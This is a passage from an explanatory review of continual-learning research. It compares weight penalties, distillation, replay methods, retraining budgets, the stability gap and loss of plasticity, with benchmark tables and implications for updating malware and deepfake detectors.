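When Li and Hoiem updated a network repeatedly, they recorded fresh outputs from the latest version before each update, so any errors that version had acquired became targets for the next one. After several updates, the network was less accurate on the original task than one trained on all the data. A malware scanner has a further problem because its old and new tasks share the same two answers. If the old version classifies a new malicious file as benign, the correct label pushes the new version towards "malicious" while distillation pushes it back towards "benign".

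### Frozen weights with added modules or prompts

A model with frozen weights can still learn if its owner adds new weights and trains only those. Progressive networks, an early example, add new units for each task and connect them to the old ones. Zenke and colleagues note that this completely prevents forgetting of earlier tasks, but the network grows with each new task.

Li and Hoiem tested a smaller expansion, adding 1,024 units to each of the top three layers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 57.0% after the network learned the bird species, but bird accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 57.7% for Learning without Forgetting. Frozen features may leave out details that the new task needs. The number of weights in this design also grows with the square of the number of added tasks.

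Prompts are a smaller addition to transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many image models. A prompt here is a short list of learned numbers that the program feeds into the frozen model along with the input. The owner stores the original model and the prompts. Larger modules can take far more space. *CMAP* (2026) reports that one method adds 59.8 million parameters in specialised modules to CLIP, a model of images and text that has over 200 million.

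These methods fail when the system uses the wrong module, which can make an old ability unavailable even though all its weights are intact. Some methods need a task label with every input, while others examine the input to choose or adapt a prompt. In a detector, an evader might also fool this selection step, so the detector's owner must test it on old attacks after each update.

### The 2022 comparison by scenario

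The original papers used different networks and tests, so their scores are hard to compare. In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues ran the methods under similar conditions in all three scenarios. They used the five pairs of digits and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they divided into ten tasks of ten classes. For the photographs, they trained the network's early layers on other images and then froze them. The tables show final accuracy averaged over all tasks and include replay of 100 stored examples per class for comparison.

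| Digits | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2% | 66.9% | 21.2% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% |
| Separate networks | 99.6% | – | – |
| Replay | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| All tasks together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

| Photographs | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
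|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 74.8% | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Separate networks | 76.8% | – | – |
| Replay | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| All tasks together | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

On the digits, EWC closed 96% of the gap between naive updating and training on all tasks together when the network was given the identity of the task, but only 8% in the domain-incremental version and 1% in the class-incremental version. Distillation did better on the photographs, where it closed about 40% of the gap in both the domain-incremental and class-incremental versions.

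Even the task-incremental results are less impressive than they look, because the separate networks outperformed both weight penalties. Those networks divided the same total number of trainable weights among the tasks and could not forget. Sharing weights between tasks is useful in this scenario only if training on one task improves performance on others.

Detectors mostly face the domain-incremental scenario, where EWC scored about three points higher than naive updating in both tests. It had done much better on the shuffled-pixel tasks, which are also domain-incremental. Shuffling makes the inputs of different tasks almost unrelated, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that the early layers used largely separate weights for each task. Successive malware or deepfake tasks are likely to overlap more, so EWC's success on shuffled pixels is weak evidence that it would protect a detector.

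### Why weight penalties fail when classes are added

Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1 and later learns to tell 2 from 3. If each image comes with a task label, the network only needs to keep the first skill while learning the second. Without the label, it must also tell 1 from 2, though it has never trained on those two digits together. A penalty that preserves the old weights preserves the old distinctions, but it doesn't teach the network to tell 1 from 2.

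Training on the new digits also makes the network less likely to predict the old ones. The network gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For an image of a 2, the gradient update lowers the scores of all the other classes, including 0 and 1. Every image of a new digit lowers the scores for 0 and 1, and the new training data has no images of 0 or 1 to raise them again.

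For example, an image of a 1 might originally score 2 for "0" and 6 for "1". After the update, both scores might fall by 8, to −6 and −2, while "2" scores 1 and "3" scores 0. If a task label limits the choice to "0" and "1", the network still answers "1", but without the label it compares all four scores and answers "2", even though it can still tell a 0 from a 1.

de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, argue that better importance estimates cannot solve this problem. The push against the old classes differs from one new example to the next, whereas a weight penalty depends only on the current weights and can offset at most the average push. They tested the argument on two digit tasks with a network small enough to compute the full Fisher information, including interactions between weights. The class-incremental loss still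 rose again after an initial fall.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work shows that many published EWC scores are too low, because researchers compute the Fisher information in different ways and often don't report which. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of these methods in the task-incremental scenario. On five tasks of two photograph classes each, the exact calculation gave 84.9% accuracy, a shortcut in popular software libraries gave 83.4%, and naive updating gave 69.5%. The exact calculation on only 500 old examples gave 84.6%. The best penalty strength λ differed by orders of magnitude between methods, so a value copied from another paper may make EWC look far worse than it is.

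In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) identified a related fault in a common version of EWC, which uses only the gradient for the correct label. That gradient almost disappears when the model is confident in that label. For the correct class's output weights, the importance contains the factor (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct answer. The factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but 0.0001 when p is 99%. In the exact calculation, the factor is p(1 − p), which falls only to 0.0099. Raising the penalty strength λ can't fully correct the problem, because the examples with the highest p still have the least influence.

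Liu and Chang reversed the signs of the class scores while estimating importance, so that confident correct answers produced large gradients. They tested this in the class-incremental scenario on 100 ImageNet classes. When the network learned 50 classes first and the rest in ten updates, the change raised final accuracy from 5.8% to 58.9%. This test favours rigid models, because a model that classified the first 50 classes perfectly and learned nothing else would score 50%. With 20 equal tasks, the change raised accuracy only from 5.3% to 17.2%. They also used one of the libraries that van de Ven criticises, so a more careful version of ordinary EWC might have narrowed the gap.

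These gains show that better importance estimates can help in class-incremental learning, contrary to the strongest reading of de Haan and colleagues' argument. A penalty can still reduce forgetting even if it cannot counteract every harmful update. But de Haan and colleagues found no such benefit from the established methods. EWC, a version of EWC with a single running penalty, and synaptic intelligence all scored within two points of naive updating in three class-incremental tests. On the digits they scored about 20%, while replay with 200 stored examples scored 71.1%.

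In the same study, weight penalties performed poorly even when the model was given task labels. On 200 classes of photographs, the three methods scored 34–36%, compared with 28.0% for naive updating, 39.0% for replay and 82.0% for training on all tasks together. Naive updating used a different training algorithm, so the penalties may not account for all of the gain over it.

Weight penalties look more useful when they restrict small additions to a large pretrained model. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) applied EWC to low-rank adapters, which are compact sets of added weights. The combination beat other adapter methods and three established prompt methods on most of the paper's image datasets. On DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other image styles, it scored 3.4 points below a model trained on all tasks together, while a leading adapter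 method without the penalty scored 5.6 points below.

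## Experiments on replaying old data

Replay keeps some of the old data, while weight penalties and distillation are substitutes for data the owner no longer has. In the 2022 comparison of methods by scenario, replaying stored examples clearly outperformed EWC, synaptic intelligence and Learning without Forgetting whenever the network had no task labels.

### Experience replay

In the simplest form, *experience replay*, the training program keeps a buffer of old examples and, at every step, adds a random batch from it to the batch of new examples. Mistakes on old examples therefore count towards the loss, which they don't in naive updating.

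*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) tested how small the replay buffer can be. The network learned 17 tasks of five photograph classes each. It saw each new example only once and received a task label with every input. Average accuracy was 40.6% with naive updating and 41.2% with EWC. Replay reached 56.2% with one stored example per class and 68.5% with 13, about the same as training on all the tasks together (68.3%). Training took 116 seconds with replay, 159 with EWC and 87 with naive updating.

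To find out why repeated training on so few examples didn't make the network memorise them and learn nothing general, the same researchers stored ten digits from an old task and used rotated digits as the new task. Training on the ten stored digits alone cut accuracy on the old task from 85% to 40%. Adding the new task's data limited the damage when the rotation was small, because much of what the network learned from the new digits also applied to the old ones. But when the rotation was so large that an upside-down 2 could look like a 5, adding the new data reduced accuracy further, to 30%. A detector could face a similar conflict if new benign software closely resembles old malware, and a handful of stored examples might then be too few.

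Replay also works on a much larger scale. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, trained game-playing agents on 900 million frames. Buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames worked about equally well, and agents with a buffer of 5 million frames forgot only slightly more.

### Reservoir sampling and rare cases

A buffer of fixed size needs a rule for what to keep. *Reservoir sampling* keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far, without knowing in advance how much data will arrive. For a buffer with m slots:

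1. Store the first m examples.
2. When example number n arrives, draw a random whole number from 1 to n.
3. If the number is m or less, put the new example in that slot and discard the one that was there. Otherwise, discard the new example.

After n examples, each one has probability m/n of being in the buffer. The newest example enters with probability m/n by construction. An older one was in the buffer with probability m/(n − 1) before this step and keeps its slot with probability (n − 1)/n, and the product is again m/n.

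A buffer that gives every example an equal chance of being kept can lose all its examples of a rare tactic. Suppose a detector's buffer has 1,000 slots and the detector's owner has seen 100,000 examples, of which 100 used a particular evasion tactic. Each example has a 1% chance of being in the buffer, so the buffer holds one example of the tactic on average. The chance that it holds none is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the tactic then disappears while another 900,000 examples arrive, the average falls to 0.1 and the chance of holding none rises to about 90%. If none remain, later updates have no stored example to help the detector keep recognizing the tactic in case it returns.

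A single stored example of the tactic also gives weak protection. If each training step replays ten of the 1,000 stored examples, the tactic appears in only one step in a hundred. Tripling the buffer to 3,000 slots would raise the chance of keeping at least one example of the tactic to 95%, but such examples would be just as rare within the buffer.

The owner can instead reserve slots. Dividing 1,000 slots among 50 tactics guarantees 20 for each, but only if every example is labelled with its tactic. If the labels only distinguish malicious from benign files, the owner can guarantee 500 slots for each class but none for any particular tactic.

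Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues compared reservoir sampling with reserving an equal number of slots for each class. With an average of one slot per class, reservoir sampling lost some early classes entirely and scored 53.1%, against 56.2% for reserved slots. With 13 slots per class, reservoir sampling scored higher, 68.5% against 64.3%, partly because reserved slots for future classes stay empty early in training. A hybrid method starts with reservoir sampling and switches to reserved slots once any class has only one example left. It did at least as well as reserved slots throughout the sequence.

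### iCaRL

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, combined replay with a more deliberate choice of examples, distillation and a different way of classifying. The method uses the network's *features*, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes from an input:

1. For each class, choose stored examples one at a time so that the average of their features stays as close as possible to the average for the whole class.
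2. During an update, train on the new data and the stored examples, while using distillation to preserve the old version's outputs for the old classes.
3. Classify a new input by finding the class whose stored examples have the closest average features.

The earliest choices approximate the average best, so the program can drop the last items from each class's list when new classes need space. The third step also helps after an update because the class averages are computed with the current network and change with its features, whereas the weights of an ordinary output layer can become outdated.

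iCaRL learned 100 classes of photographs, ten per update, with 2,000 stored images. Its accuracy averaged 64.1% across updates. Distillation without stored images averaged 44.4%. Replay without distillation or iCaRL's classification rule averaged 58.1%, so stored images accounted for most of the gain.

When each update added only two classes, and there were therefore many more updates, replay alone matched the full method's accuracy of 57.0%. Adding distillation while keeping the ordinary output layer reduced accuracy to 36.6%. Distillation can therefore lower accuracy over a long series of small updates, which is how many deployed models change.

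iCaRL's selection rule is also a poor fit for rare tactics. If "malicious" is a single class, a tactic that makes up 0.1% of it barely affects the class average, so the rule has little reason to store an example of it.

### GEM and A-GEM

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which uses stored examples to check each training step instead of training on them directly. GEM computes one gradient for the new data and one for the stored examples of each old task, then takes the dot product of the new gradient with each old one. If a dot product is negative, a small step that helps the new task would raise that old task's loss. In that case, GEM replaces the new gradient with the closest one that has no negative dot product with any old gradient.

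A-GEM uses less computation than GEM because it checks the new gradient only against the average gradient of a random batch from the buffer. Suppose the new gradient is (1, −2) and the old one is (1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so A-GEM changes the new gradient to (1.5, −1.5), which makes the dot product zero. To a first approximation, the step then doesn't affect the old loss. Experience replay would average the two original gradients to get (1, −0.5), whose dot product with the old gradient is 0.5, so the step would also reduce the old loss.

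This difference may explain why the gradient checks usually do worse than replay. In a test by Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues with one stored example per class, A-GEM scored 54.9%, well above EWC's 41.2% but slightly below replay's 56.2%. A-GEM also took twice as long to train as replay and, unlike replay, did not perfectly fit even the stored examples.

### DER++

A stored label records only the right answer. The old model's full outputs contain more, such as how strongly a picture of a cat also resembled a dog. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, therefore stored the network's raw class scores with each example when it entered the buffer. Their method, DER++, minimises

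new loss + α × (squared difference between stored and current scores) + β × (loss on stored labels)

where α and β set the weight of each term. The labels matter because the stored scores may include the old model's mistakes. An earlier version, DER, used only the scores.

Buzzega and colleagues compared the methods on ten classes of photographs split into five class-incremental tasks, and on 20 domain-incremental tasks of digits rotated by different angles. The table shows average accuracy after the last task for each total number of stored examples.

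| Method | Photographs, 200 stored | Photographs, 5,120 stored | Rotated digits, 200 stored | Rotated digits, 5,120 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 19.6% | 19.6% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| A-GEM | 20.0% | 22.0% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| GEM | 25.5% | 25.3% | 80.8% | 88.6% |
| iCaRL | 49.0% | 55.1% | – | – |
| Experience replay | 44.8% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 93.5% |
| DER++ | 64.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
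| All tasks together | 92.2% | 92.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

DER++ helped most when the buffer was small. On the photographs, it beat experience replay by 20 points with 200 stored examples but by only three with 5,120. GEM and A-GEM helped on the digits but barely improved on naive updating when the network had to tell all the photograph classes apart.

Weight penalties sometimes beat replay. On 20 tasks with shuffled pixels, a version of EWC scored 75.8%, experience replay with 200 stored examples scored 72.4%, and DER++ scored 83.6%. A detector that only separates malicious from benign files may gain less from DER++ than these tests suggest, because its scores for two classes carry less information than scores for ten.

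### Generative replay

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, replaced the buffer of stored examples with a generator, a second network that imitates old data. At each update, the generator produces imitations of old inputs, and the previous classifier labels them. A new classifier and a new generator then train on a mix of generated and new data. The owner can delete the real examples, but each new generator learns about the oldest tasks only from the previous generator's output, so errors can build up.

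Computation also limits replay. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) points out that if each update can use only a fixed number of generated examples, some forgetting will remain as tasks accumulate, although it need not be catastrophic.

Generative replay works well on simple images. In results that Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) collected in *GDumb*, it scored 99.5% on the five pairs of digits when given task labels. It scored 15.3% on a harder class-incremental test with ten classes of photographs and one pass through the data, almost the same as naive updating (15.0%). Experience replay scored 41.3% with less than a tenth of the memory. These generators date from before 2021, and modern ones produce far better images. Developers of language models can use the model itself as the generator, as a later section describes.

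### GDumb: training on the buffer alone

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania also questioned how much these methods retain beyond what is in the buffer. Their baseline, GDumb, fills a buffer with equal numbers of examples from each class. When someone needs a model, GDumb trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. It carries no weights over from one version to the next, so a continual-learning method with the same buffer ought to beat it.

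Many did not. The table gives four of their comparisons, all on photographs. The second and third rows show averages over the sequence, and the others show accuracy at the end.

| Setting | GDumb | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, one pass through the data, 1,000 stored | 61.3% | Experience replay, 41.3% |
| 50 classes at first, then one at a time, up to 2,000 stored | 58.4% | iCaRL, 44.2% |
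| 100 classes in 20 tasks, repeated passes, 2,000 stored | 45.2% | iCaRL, 58.8% |
| Task labels given, one pass, 1,105 stored | 60.3% | Experience replay, 68.5% |

In the first row, the strongest rival of any kind scored 49.3%. GDumb does not always win, as the last two rows show. The second and third rows use similar images and buffers of similar size, yet the ranking reverses when the classes arrive in different groupings. A result from one such benchmark is therefore weak evidence about another sequence of updates.

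The rule that a method may see each new example only once may have favored GDumb. It could train on its buffer many times, while its rivals had a single pass through the stream and may never have learned the tasks properly. Buzzega and colleagues argue that such tests confuse forgetting with poor initial learning. With 50 passes per task on the same ten classes and 500 stored examples, they measured 57.7% for experience replay and 72.7% for DER++. In the GDumb paper's own tests, GDumb scored 45.8% with a buffer of the same size. The training settings differed, but gaps this large suggest that good methods retain something useful outside the buffer.

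*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), a successor to *GDumb*, found that fixed random features computed from raw pixels beat the features that networks learned in single-pass training. It also criticises GDumb for discarding everything a model could learn from the rest of the stream. GDumb is still a useful check for the owner of a deployed model. If retraining from scratch on a balanced sample of the archive works as well as a complicated update method, retraining is preferable because it is simpler, although it can cause more negative flips.

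### Comparisons with a fixed computing budget

Most of these experiments limit storage and leave computation unlimited. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) instead kept all past data available and fixed the amount of computation for each update, on the grounds that computation costs far more than storage. They estimated that storing one large benchmark costs a few cents a month, while training on it once costs about $100.

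In the main tests, a network already trained on 1,000 classes of photographs learned 1,000 more over 20 updates. Each update allowed 400 training steps of 1,500 images, enough to cover a quarter to a half of the stored data. In another test, the network learned to recognise landmarks from 580,000 photographs, presented in the order people had uploaded them, with 100 steps per update.

Methods that need extra computation got fewer training steps. Distillation must also run the old model on every example, so it got 267 steps instead of 400. Methods that score stored examples to find the most useful ones got 200. The baseline, which the paper calls "Naive" even though it uses replay, replayed examples from the whole archive, with equal numbers from each class. The table shows accuracy averaged over the updates.

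| New data | Balanced replay | With distillation added |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new classes, mixed together | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| 1,000 new classes, a few at a time | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Landmarks in order of upload | 35.7% | 26.4% |

Choosing examples by their estimated usefulness also did worse than simple sampling, and training only on the newest data made the model forget the original 1,000 classes. The baseline stayed ahead of distillation when the researchers divided the landmark data into 50 or 200 updates and kept the total computation the same. More computation per update narrowed the final gap, from 11.4 points with 40 steps to 3.9 points with 400.

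Ghiani and colleagues consider cumulative retraining infeasible for malware vendors. The study suggests that a vendor could instead keep the whole archive and train each update on a balanced sample that fits its budget. This would lose some accuracy, since a model trained on all the data at once with the entire budget did better than any of the sequential methods. The study also doesn't rule out that distillation or careful selection helps with a small buffer, because every method had access to the full archive.

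### The stability gap

Researchers usually test a model after each update finishes. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested models after every training step in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022). They found that old abilities drop sharply at the start of an update and then partly or fully recover. They call this temporary loss the *stability gap*, and it occurred with experience replay, GEM, EWC, synaptic intelligence and distillation.

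In one test, a network with replay learned 100 photograph classes in 20 tasks and finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%. But during later training, accuracy on the earlier tasks had dropped to lows that averaged 0.5%. The gap between final and lowest accuracy was wider when tasks differed more. In a domain-incremental test with three sets of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80° lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and the average low by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

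De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the gradients. When an update begins, the model already fits the stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero and the new data determine almost the whole step. Replay counteracts the forgetting only after the loss on the old data has risen. EWC's penalty and the distillation loss have the same weakness, because both are zero until the model has changed.

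A model with two weights shows that the loss on an old task can rise temporarily even when all the old data is replayed. Suppose the old loss is ½w₁² and the new loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Training starts at (0, 0), which solves the old task, and (0, 1) solves both. With a learning rate of 0.5 on the sum of the two losses, the first step goes to (0.5, 0.5) and raises the old loss from 0 to 0.125. Later steps bring w₁ back towards zero, and by the tenth step the old loss is about 0.001.

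The gap matters most for a model that serves users while it trains, because every request during the drop goes to a version that has lost old abilities. De Lange and colleagues warn that an adversary who controls some of the incoming data could temporarily lower performance by changing that data suddenly. A malware scanner might then let old malicious files through. An owner can avoid this by training a separate copy and switching to it only after it passes tests on old cases. Those tests are especially important for short emergency updates, which may end before the old abilities recover.

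### Privacy and deletion

Replay depends on permission to keep old examples. *FETCH* (2024) notes that licences and privacy concerns can rule out storing raw data. iCaRL needs the original images, so Rebuffi and colleagues left this case for future work. DER++ also needs the original inputs, along with its stored scores.

Keeping only a small buffer of old examples does not solve the problem of mandatory deletion. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues point out that if the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or a company's own policy requires deletion after a few months, the training algorithm cannot exempt a few examples. A six-month retention limit would remove every stored example of a tactic last seen a year ago, even if the owner had reserved space for them. A single deletion request could also remove the only stored example of a rare case.

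Deleting the buffer may not be enough either, because trained models retain information about their training data. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues cite work that reconstructed many training examples from a model's weights alone. In generative replay, a generator that imitates old data well may also reproduce personal details from it. If the law requires a model to forget what it learned from particular people, methods that preserve its old outputs make it harder to comply. Under such rules, an owner could replay only data it is allowed to keep, such as synthetic cases or examples from people who have consented, and would need to check that these still cover the old tactics.

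## Experiments with many rounds of retraining

Most of the experiments described so far used five to twenty updates, and a detector updated daily would reach that many within three weeks. Over hundreds of updates, forgetting could keep accumulating, level off, or reverse when old material returns. Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn, which makes forgotten skills harder to restore.

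### Tasks that come back

In most benchmarks, each task appears only once. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) built sequences of 500 to 1,000 tasks in which the same classes kept recurring. For each task, a program picked a few classes at random from a standard image collection. The researchers trained the network only on those classes, without replay, and then tested it on every class in the collection.

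After the first few tasks, the networks performed poorly on all but the latest one, as in shorter benchmarks. But over hundreds of tasks, their accuracy on handwritten digits rose, and with most training settings it eventually matched that of a network trained on all ten digits together. This fits the proof that repeating tasks reduces forgetting in linear regression.

Another test by Lesort and colleagues suggests why accuracy improved. They trained a network on five classes of photographs, then on unrelated tasks with scrambled pixels, and retrained it on the five classes at regular intervals. Its accuracy on those classes collapsed between retrainings, but its accuracy after one pass of retraining tended to rise as the cycle repeated. The weights therefore kept useful traces of the task even while the network's answers were wrong, as Hetherington and Seidenberg had found in 1989.

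How much a network retained depended on how often a class returned. In one sequence of 1,000 tasks, each of 100 photograph classes had its own chance of appearing. The table shows average accuracy over the last 100 tasks.

| How often a class appears | Narrowest network | Widest network |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 tasks | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| Once in 10 to 100 tasks | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 tasks | 0.2% | 1.6% |
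| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The bottom row is weak evidence about forgetting, because many of those classes would never have appeared. The two middle rows matter more for detectors. A tactic that returns once a year appears in about one in 50 weekly updates, or one in 365 daily updates. The daily figure is in the range where these networks retained almost nothing, though the comparison is rough because daily updates would also be smaller.

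The training program for these networks also ignored the scores of classes absent from the current task, so new examples could not push those scores down. This would not help a detector that only separates malicious from benign files, because every update contains both classes.

Lesort and colleagues then tried replaying only the classes that returned once in 10 to 100 tasks. This added 21% to the computation, whereas replaying every past class would have added 873%. The method beat random replay that used the same amount of computation, but it deliberately skipped the rarest classes, and an evader would have most to gain from tactics that are just as rare.

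### Yearly and monthly updates on web data

Recurrence happens naturally in web data, where new pages repeat much of what older pages contain. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) used seven batches of web data, dated 2016 to 2022, to train models that match images with captions. They then tested each model on images and captions from every year. The table gives their results for the second-largest dataset. The last column shows the final model's accuracy on ImageNet, which has no time order.

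| Method | Relative computation | Earlier years | Current year | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 1 | 52.6% | 58.4% | 44.7% |
| Replay of a limited sample, split equally among past years | 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 47.7% |
| Cumulative retraining from current weights | 1 | 62.1% | 57.3% | 48.9% |
| The same with more computation | 1.5 | 63.0% | 57.8% | 53.0% |
| Cumulative retraining from scratch | 4 | 64.3% | 58.6% | 53.6% |

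Naive updating kept up with new data but scored nearly 12 points lower on data from earlier years than retraining from scratch. Training further from the current weights, with all the old data included, closed most of that gap using a quarter of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models with three billion parameters on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first month, then on another 330 billion split equally across 113 monthly updates. For comparison, the researchers trained a new model from scratch for about every two years of data. Together, these seven models used 2.6 times as many tokens as one repeatedly updated model.

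The table shows perplexity relative to that of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| Learning without Forgetting | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| EWC | +5.7% | +1.1% |
| Replay with equal shares for all months | +0.1% | +4.5% |
| Replay with half the data new | +0.7% | +0.7% |
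| The same, with a learning rate that falls over the years | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% |

Distillation prevented none of the forgetting, and EWC prevented only about a third. Replay prevented nearly all of it, even though each old month contributed only about 13 million of the 2.9 billion tokens in the last update when half the data was new. Giving every month an equal share of the data worked less well over so many months because new data made up less than 1% of the final update. The series of models trained from scratch did poorly on the current month mainly because its latest model could be nearly two years old.

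Forgetting under naive updating became significant after a few years of updates, but it varied by subject. The model's performance on documentation for NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s, improved until 2016 and then declined until 2024. The model retained facts from Wikipedia without replay, probably because later web pages repeated them. Replay worsened performance on PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because too much of the replayed data predated it. When all months had equal shares of the data, perplexity on current PyTorch documentation was 12.6% above the reference model's, compared with 0.2% below it under naive updating.

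On 22 general tests, the best updated model scored 50.1%, slightly below the 50.6% scored by the reference model, which was retrained from scratch. A model that started from the May 2013 weights and then trained on all the later months at once scored 49.9%. Starting from old weights may therefore explain part of the gap.

### The cost of starting from old weights

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, isolated the effect of starting from old weights. They trained one network on half of an image collection and then on the whole collection (a warm start), and another on the whole collection from random weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but on new photographs in ten classes the warm-started network scored 74.4% and the other 78.0%. With 100 classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. The two halves came from the same source and the second stage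 included all the earlier data, so neither concept drift nor missing old data can explain the difference.

When the researchers added 1,000 images at a time, the gap grew as data accumulated. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed it, but training with those settings took about as long as starting from scratch.

Their remedy, *shrink and perturb*, changes every weight before each update:

starting weight = λ × old weight + small random number

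where λ is between 0 and 1. As in the stability gap, new examples dominate the training of a warm-started network because it already fits the old ones. Shrinking the weights counters this by making the network less confident, without necessarily changing its answers. In a simple three-layer network, for example, λ = 0.6 multiplies the class scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. If the scores were 4 and 0, the probability of the first class falls from 98% to 70%, but it remains the answer.

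With λ = 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of one retrained from scratch and trained much faster. But all the old data remained available, so this result does not show that the network would keep old skills after shrinking followed by naive updating.

Later work has adjusted how much of the old network to keep. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) multiplied each old weight by 0.4 and added 0.1 times a new random weight. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) reset only some of the weights before training on a new dataset. Resetting 5% of the weights typically worked best for one dataset, and resetting 10–25% worked best for two others. Less effective reset methods did more harm as the share of reset weights increased.

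Warm starting sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. When Garg and colleagues divided ImageNet into eight random parts and added them one by one, final accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 80.9% for training on everything at once. Starting from scratch also needs enough computation to be worthwhile. On a collection of Flickr photographs, models that restarted each year matched 13.2% of pairs from earlier years, while models that continued from old weights matched 66.4% with the same amount of computation.

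### Loss of plasticity

Much longer sequences can damage learning more severely. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks, each requiring them to tell two ImageNet classes apart. For each task, they trained a network for 250 passes through 1,200 images and then tested it on 200 others. Because they tested it only on the current pair and the tasks did not get harder, a decline in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

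Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, at every learning rate tested, they did only slightly better than a linear model or did worse.

Retraining on all the old data protects against forgetting, but it does not guarantee that a network will keep learning well. In one test, a network learned 100 photograph classes, five at a time, while continuing to train on all the earlier ones. It initially did better than networks retrained from scratch on the same classes, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs.

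Dormant units are one likely cause. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that sum is negative for every training example, the unit is dormant. Its gradient is zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In a sequence of 800 shuffled-pixel tasks, up to 25% of units became dormant with ordinary gradient descent, and about 60% did with Adam, a popular training algorithm. The weights also grew larger and the units' outputs became more alike.

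These changes do not fully explain the decline. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, increased the loss of plasticity but did not noticeably worsen any of the three measures. *AltNet* (2025) still describes the precise cause as unknown.

Larger models seem to delay the problem. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a sequence of languages and tested how well they could then learn Vietnamese. All sizes eventually lost plasticity. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the delay. Plasticity also declined when the mix of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. The largest of these models had about a tenth as many parameters as those in *TiC-LM*, and far larger models might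 stay plastic through any realistic number of updates.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing the least useful units with new ones. After each ordinary training step, the program does the following in every hidden layer:

1. Add one to each unit's age and update its *utility*, a running estimate of how much it contributes to the next layer:

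   utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |unit's output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

2. Consider only units older than a set age, because new ones need time to become useful.
3. Add a tiny fraction of the number of these units to a running count. When the count passes one, reset the unit with the lowest utility and subtract one from the count.
4. Give the reset unit random incoming weights, zero outgoing weights, zero utility and zero age.

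In the test with 100 classes, the program replaced a fraction of 0.00001 of the units in the 512-unit last hidden layer at each step, or about one unit every 200 steps. This eliminated the loss of plasticity, and final accuracy was 76.1%. In the sequence of ImageNet pairs, the method outperformed shrink-and-perturb and an ordinary penalty on large weights, both of which also maintained plasticity. On the 5,000th pair, it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a completely reset network needed about 125.

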